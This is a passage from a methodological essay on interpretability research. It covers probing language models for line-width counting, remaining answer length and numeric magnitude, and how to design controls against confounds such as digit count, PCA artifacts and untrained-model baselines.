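| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

The stronger models had smooth curves much like Haiku's, so the finding isn't unique to Claude. GPT-2 had an R² of only 0.363 and predicted at most 20 per cent of line breaks. But every R² is below the 0.94 that a token counter could reach, so we can't conclude from these scores that the models track characters. The probe score is also a poor guide to behaviour, since Pythia-410m predicted far more line breaks than Pythia-160m despite a slightly lower R².

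The shape of the curve needs similar caution. In the plane of the top two PCA directions, the curves for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B complete one turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the line width. PCA can turn any smooth sequence into waves whose length depends on the range the sequence covers, as Karkada's group showed with calendar years. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would show whether the length of the turn comes from the model or from the chosen line width.

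T-Tech made no interventions, so its results can't show that open models use the curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by removing the three main directions of the curve at layer 5. The model's line breaks moved much further from the right place at every width they tried, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. This suggests that the model needs something in the curve's three directions, but the control is rather weak. Three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average less than 0.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and the curve's directions probably contain far more. Removing three directions that have as much variance as the curve's but don't follow the count would be a fairer comparison.

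Todd's group also tried to improve the count. The original model's line breaks missed by 13.5 characters on average. Training it on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6. Training it only to make the curve closer to an ideal helix, without showing it any correct answers, reduced the error to 7.3. But copying the cleaner curve into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement from the helix training must have come from other changes it made to the model. A model can therefore depend on a representation of a quantity even when something else limits its performance.

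### How much text remains

The final length of a model's answer is also not written down anywhere, and it lies in the future while the model is still writing. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write before ending its answer. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of questions.

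Token position is a confound because the remaining length falls by one with every token. To control for this, the researchers built a countdown that estimates the total length from the last hidden state of the question and subtracts one at each step. The table gives average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions | Same guess every time | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
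| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases across all models and sets of questions. In those cases the hidden states contain information about the remaining length beyond the original estimate and the position. Part of the original estimate comes from simple features of the question. For GSM8K, the question's length and words improved on a constant guess by about half as much as the hidden state did.

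The extra information during an answer could also be fairly shallow, because text near the end of an answer looks different from text near the beginning. In one example, Qwen3-4B has just written what looks like its final answer, an age in bold, and the probe predicts 7 tokens left when there are 805. After the model writes "Wait", the prediction soon rises to 277. A probe that had learned what the last line of an answer looks like would make the same mistake, although the model may really have been about to stop.

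The probe's length prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens over 55 occurrences of "Wait", while predictions at comparable positions fell by 0.7. The model may be revising an estimate of the work ahead. But the probe reads all layers at once, including the input layer, which identifies the token, so it could simply have learned that a lot of text tends to follow "Wait". The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Their comparison doesn't rule it out because they matched tokens by position and by the size of the probe's errors, but not by word.

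Probes trained on one kind of text often failed on another, which is evidence against a single scale for remaining length. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess on other datasets in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on prompts that asked the model to count up or down did so in only 2 of 28. In the counting tasks, the number the model has just written almost determines how much is left, so a probe can succeed there without finding a general measure of length.

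For the causal test, Merzouk and colleagues pushed Llama's hidden states along the probe's direction at every token while it answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. The table shows the average answer length for layer 24.

| Dose | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

The lengths changed in the right direction, and the text stayed fairly natural as measured by the model itself. However, the researchers chose this layer and range after seeing the results for three layers, and at layer 8, a dose of 4 made answers shorter. They also didn't test random directions of the same size, which might have worked as well, and they never removed the direction to see whether the model needed it.

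The pattern of lengths gives a further reason for doubt. Suppose a model stops when its estimate of the remaining length reaches zero. If a push adds 20 tokens to every estimate, the estimate never reaches zero and the model never stops. At layer 16, a dose of 4 did make 67 per cent of answers run to the 1,024-token limit, but a push that only made the end-of-text token less likely would do the same. The modest changes at layer 24 fit a simple countdown poorly, and could come from a push towards longer explanations that involves no estimate of length.

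## How should a test for magnitude be designed?

Before running a test for magnitude, researchers should write down what each explanation predicts about the distance between a language model's hidden states for two numerals. If the hidden states represent magnitude, the distance should grow with the difference in quantity. If they encode only digit count, spelling or frequency, the distance should instead grow with the difference in digit count, the edit distance or the difference in log frequency, respectively.

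These predictions roughly agree for most pairs of numbers, so the pairs on which they disagree matter most. The last column of the table uses counts that Woodin's group took from the British National Corpus, except for 1000 and 9000, where counts are assumed to follow a power law with an exponent between 0.77 and 2.05.

| Pair | Magnitude (log₁₀) | Digit count | Edit distance | Log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
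| 999 and 1000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1000 and 9000 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| 1000 and 1001 | 0.0004 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 99 and 101 | 0.009 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 101 and 999 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |

The columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The number 1000 is much further from 9000 than from 999 in magnitude, but closer to 9000 in digit count and edit distance. Because 1000 and 9000 may also be far apart in frequency, the test also needs the pair 1000 and 1001.

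The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. In magnitude, 101 is over 100 times as far from 999 as from 99. The two gaps are equal in edit distance and nearly equal in frequency, while in digit count the gap to 99 is larger. Even with digit circles of equal size and 99 written as 099, the distances are only 1.5 to 99 and 1.8 to 999. Researchers can build many similar comparisons, such as 9, 11 and 99, or 999, 1001 and 9999.

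A system that combines only digit count and leading digits would still pass a test based on distances, because its positions for numbers closely follow their magnitude. We therefore can't tell from distances alone whether the model has more than that.

### Numbers with gaps

The choice of numbers also affects whether a test can tell spacing from order. In Cacioli's set of 26 numbers, the correlation between a number's logarithm and its rank is 0.99. If a model's hidden states preserve only the order, with steps of random size between neighbouring numbers, the numbers' positions will still rise roughly evenly with rank, so they will fit a logarithm well.

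A set with gaps avoids this. If the numbers are 200, 210, 220, 230, 240 and 900, the last step on a logarithmic scale is about 30 times as long as the others. Steps of random size would rarely produce such a large difference.

Order alone can produce a line. In the study of jumps at 10 and 100, Cacioli also gave models 17 made-up words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt first listed the words in order, the hidden states followed that order. In Phi-3.5-mini, the distances between hidden states had a rank correlation of up to 0.97 with the differences in position. Without the list, this structure disappeared. A natural extension would be to give the words quantities with gaps between them, using statements such as "a glorp weighs three times as much as a blicket". The words would then have magnitudes that are not written as numerals in the prompt.

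### When regression can't separate the rivals

Researchers often put log magnitude and digit count into one regression and ask how much each explains after accounting for the other. This becomes unreliable when the two are nearly collinear, meaning that one almost determines the other. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

compared with uncorrelated predictors. For Cacioli's 26 numbers r is about 0.93, so the factor is 7.4 and the standard errors are 2.7 times as large.

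More data would shrink the standard errors but wouldn't help if the regression omits the true code. For example, the earlier system spaces numbers evenly within each digit count. When the numbers tested are spread evenly on a log scale, log magnitude explains 92 per cent of the variance in that system's positions that digit count does not explain. A high percentage is therefore evidence against a pure digit counter, but not against every code built from digits.

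It is better to weaken the correlation when choosing the numbers. Suppose half the numbers have two digits and half have three. If three quarters of each half lie close to 100, and the rest lie near 10 or just below 1000, r falls to about 0.5 and the factor to 1.3.

### Waves that PCA creates

Plotting the hidden states with PCA is easy and often produces a striking curve, but PCA produces curves from almost any data that vary smoothly. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration of this problem in neuroscience, in which PCA produced oscillating components from smooth signals that did not oscillate.

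*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how this can happen with a single signal. Suppose every neuron responds to the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

aᵢ·z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢ·τᵢ·z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA finds one component shaped like z and another shaped like z′, even though there is only one signal. If we replace time with magnitude, the entries of a hidden state could all respond to one quantity at slightly different points, and PCA would still show a curve in several dimensions.

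These artifacts have a recognisable pattern. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. For the earlier example of years from 1700 to 2020, the formulas of Karkada and colleagues give the first three components 45, 20 and 9 per cent of the variance. Association between neighbours in a sequence is therefore enough to produce a main direction with 45 per cent of the variance. *Number Representations in LLMs* reported that the main direction for numbers explained 31 to 60 per cent.

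One simple check is to repeat the analysis on half the range. In the example with years, the main wave would become about half as long, while a wave from the last digit would still repeat every ten numbers. *From Neurons to Neutrons* also found a split between even and odd numbers in a network trained on nuclear physics, which smoothness alone would not produce.

### Fitting the probe

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly, as Cacioli's did. A probe can also predict new numbers badly when it has exactly as many weights as training numbers. Karkada's group predicted years from a growing number of principal components, and the error on new years peaked when there were as many components as training years. The researcher should use several thousand different numbers, or penalise large weights. Putting the same 26 numbers into more sentences doesn't make up for having so few.

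Choosing the best layer and penalty can also inflate the score. With 32 layers and five penalties, there are 160 probes. If all were useless and independent, the best one's predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.5 with the true values of 26 test numbers. Nested cross-validation prevents this. The researcher sets some numbers aside, chooses the layer and penalty by cross-validation on the rest, and only then scores the chosen probe on the numbers she set aside. She repeats this until every number has been set aside once.

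The test must use numbers that were not in the probe's training data. Marjieh and colleagues trained their probes on 9,500 random pairs of numbers below 1000 and tested them on all pairs below 500. Each number would have appeared in about 19 training pairs, so the result doesn't show that the probes work on unfamiliar numbers. The test sentences must also be new, since *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* attributes its most precise results to probes that had fitted one prompt format.

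The test should also include whole ranges of numbers that the probe wasn't trained on, and the choice of range matters. Suppose a model stores the hundreds digit only as a point on a circle. A linear probe trained without the numbers from 500 to 599 would still put them at about 500, because 5 lies where the pattern of the other digits predicts. A probe trained only on 100 to 799 would put the 900s at about 400, because 9 is close to 0 and 1 on the circle. If the model stored magnitude on a linear scale, the probe would put them at about 900.

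A probe's failure on held-out values at the end of the range is harder to interpret than its success. The model could store magnitude along a curve, and a linear probe would fail where the curve bends away from the probe's training examples. Holding out ranges in the middle as well helps to distinguish this case from one where the model doesn't represent magnitude.

### Control tasks and selectivity

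The control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* gives each word one random label, which stays the same in every sentence. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Of the part-of-speech probes described earlier, the linear one had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the more flexible one had 4.5. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points).

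For numerals, the researcher can create a control by labelling each number with the logarithm of another number chosen at random. This control is useful only if the same numerals appear in both training and test sentences. If every test number is new, a probe cannot learn its random label from training, so even a probe that memorises heavily will fail the control and look selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the method's control gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. It proposes comparing the hidden states with a simpler version of them, such as a fixed vector for each word. The objection is weaker for magnitude, because the correct value of 200 rarely changes between sentences.

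*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts to get labels from the model itself. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper suggests that hidden states may contain enough information to learn the random labels. Numerals are easy to tell apart, so low selectivity could similarly reflect how well the hidden states identify each number.

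*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Random labels take many more bits than labels that follow a simple rule, even if a flexible probe eventually memorises the random ones. Description length is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how easily a probe can extract magnitude. But digit count is also easy to extract, so the test still needs controls for surface features.

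The most useful recent controls target a particular confound, the position of a hidden state in the written solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written solution would help a model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases.

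To control for digit count instead of position, the researcher would shuffle the magnitudes among numbers of the same length. Zhu's third number, c, was a similar control. For numbers spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to a million, a probe that reads only digit count would score about 0.97 on both the real and the shuffled labels. A probe that scored 0.99 on the real labels would improve on that by only about 0.02, but it would explain about two thirds of the variance that digit count leaves over. The researcher should therefore report that share alongside the difference. Shuffling among numbers that also share a first digit would make the control stricter.

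### Untrained models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that methods for studying AI models can also find convincing patterns in networks with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the model and calculating

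p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

This test changes some apparently clear results. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none reliably beat the probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The paper also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on world places with a small Pythia model. The model's trained input vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better, though the difference was statistically clear by the last layers.

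Other methods have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar scores for features from trained and randomised models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features from untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for those from trained models, where 0.5 is chance. It attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers.

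For numerals, how well a probe does on a model with random weights will depend on the tokeniser. Llama-3 has a single token for 510 and another for 520, so with fully random weights their input vectors are unrelated, and a probe should fail on numbers it wasn't trained on. Mistral splits both numbers into digit tokens, so even random layers may pass on enough information about the digits for a probe to estimate magnitude. The researcher therefore needs this random-weights baseline for every model she tests.

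The researcher also has to decide which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained input vectors and randomising only the layers tests whether the trained layers add anything. If they don't, any magnitude scale the model has is already in the input vectors.

### The steps in order of cost

The order below assumes a model with a few billion parameters. At every step, the researcher should apply the length controls described earlier. For places and dates, she should add static word embeddings as a baseline.

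| Step | Main cost | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare distances for pairs on which the codes disagree | One run per sentence | Magnitude explains the distances better than digit count, spelling or frequency alone | Something else dominates the distances, though a weaker magnitude code may exist |
| 2. Probe new numbers, ranges and sentences, with shuffled labels | Thousands of runs and some fitting | A weighted sum can recover magnitude beyond the features that the controls hold fixed | No linear scale covers the range at that layer, though a curved one may |
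| 3. Try the same probe on number words and scientific notation | New sentences | One scale covers several ways of writing a number | The model may have a separate code for each notation |
| 4. Repeat step 2 on randomised copies | Up to 100 times the cost of step 2 | Training the randomised parts improved the scale | The remaining parts already supply what the probe reads |
| 5. Change the magnitude and check the answer | Many runs for each layer, dose and random direction | The model can use the scale for that task | The model may use another layer or another copy of the magnitude |
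| 6. Retrain on text in which frequency doesn't follow size | A training run for each version | The order of the numbers doesn't come from frequency | Frequency produced at least part of the order |

I would continue after a failure at step 1, because digits or spelling could dominate the distances even if a magnitude scale occupies a few directions. A failure at step 2 on new numbers in the middle of the range is much more serious. I would then try a curved probe and other layers, but I wouldn't intervene until I had found a scale to change.

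Passing the first four steps supports the claim that the hidden states contain magnitude and that training helped put it there. Only step 5 tests whether the model uses it. The questions in that step need to be hard enough that an intervention can change the answers, and the researcher should remove the direction as well as push the hidden states along it.

### What carries over from research on children

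The most useful lesson from the dispute over children's number-line estimates is to test where the theories disagree, as they do in the top quarter of the line. Tests of language models can also vary the readout while keeping the numbers the same, and treat two formulas as nearly tied when one fits only slightly better.

Other difficulties arise only with children. Correcting a child affects the child's later answers, so Opfer and Siegler needed separate groups to compare corrections at 5, 150 and 725. A researcher can run every condition on the same model by restoring it to its original state after each change. She can also test thousands of numbers without tiring the model or giving it practice. If the developers saved copies during training, she can test each copy in the same way to see when the scale appears.

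A researcher can also read a model's hidden states directly and change them, whereas a psychologist has only the child's marks. Nobody can raise a child in a world where large numbers are more common than small ones, but a researcher can train a small model on text where they are.

Psychologists have one advantage because they can test many children. Opfer and Siegler tested 61 second graders, each a separate case, whereas a study of one model has only one case, even if it uses thousands of numerals. Several models trained on the same text aren't fully independent either. To make a claim about language models in general, the researcher would have to repeat the study on models with different tokenisers and training text, and count each model as one case.
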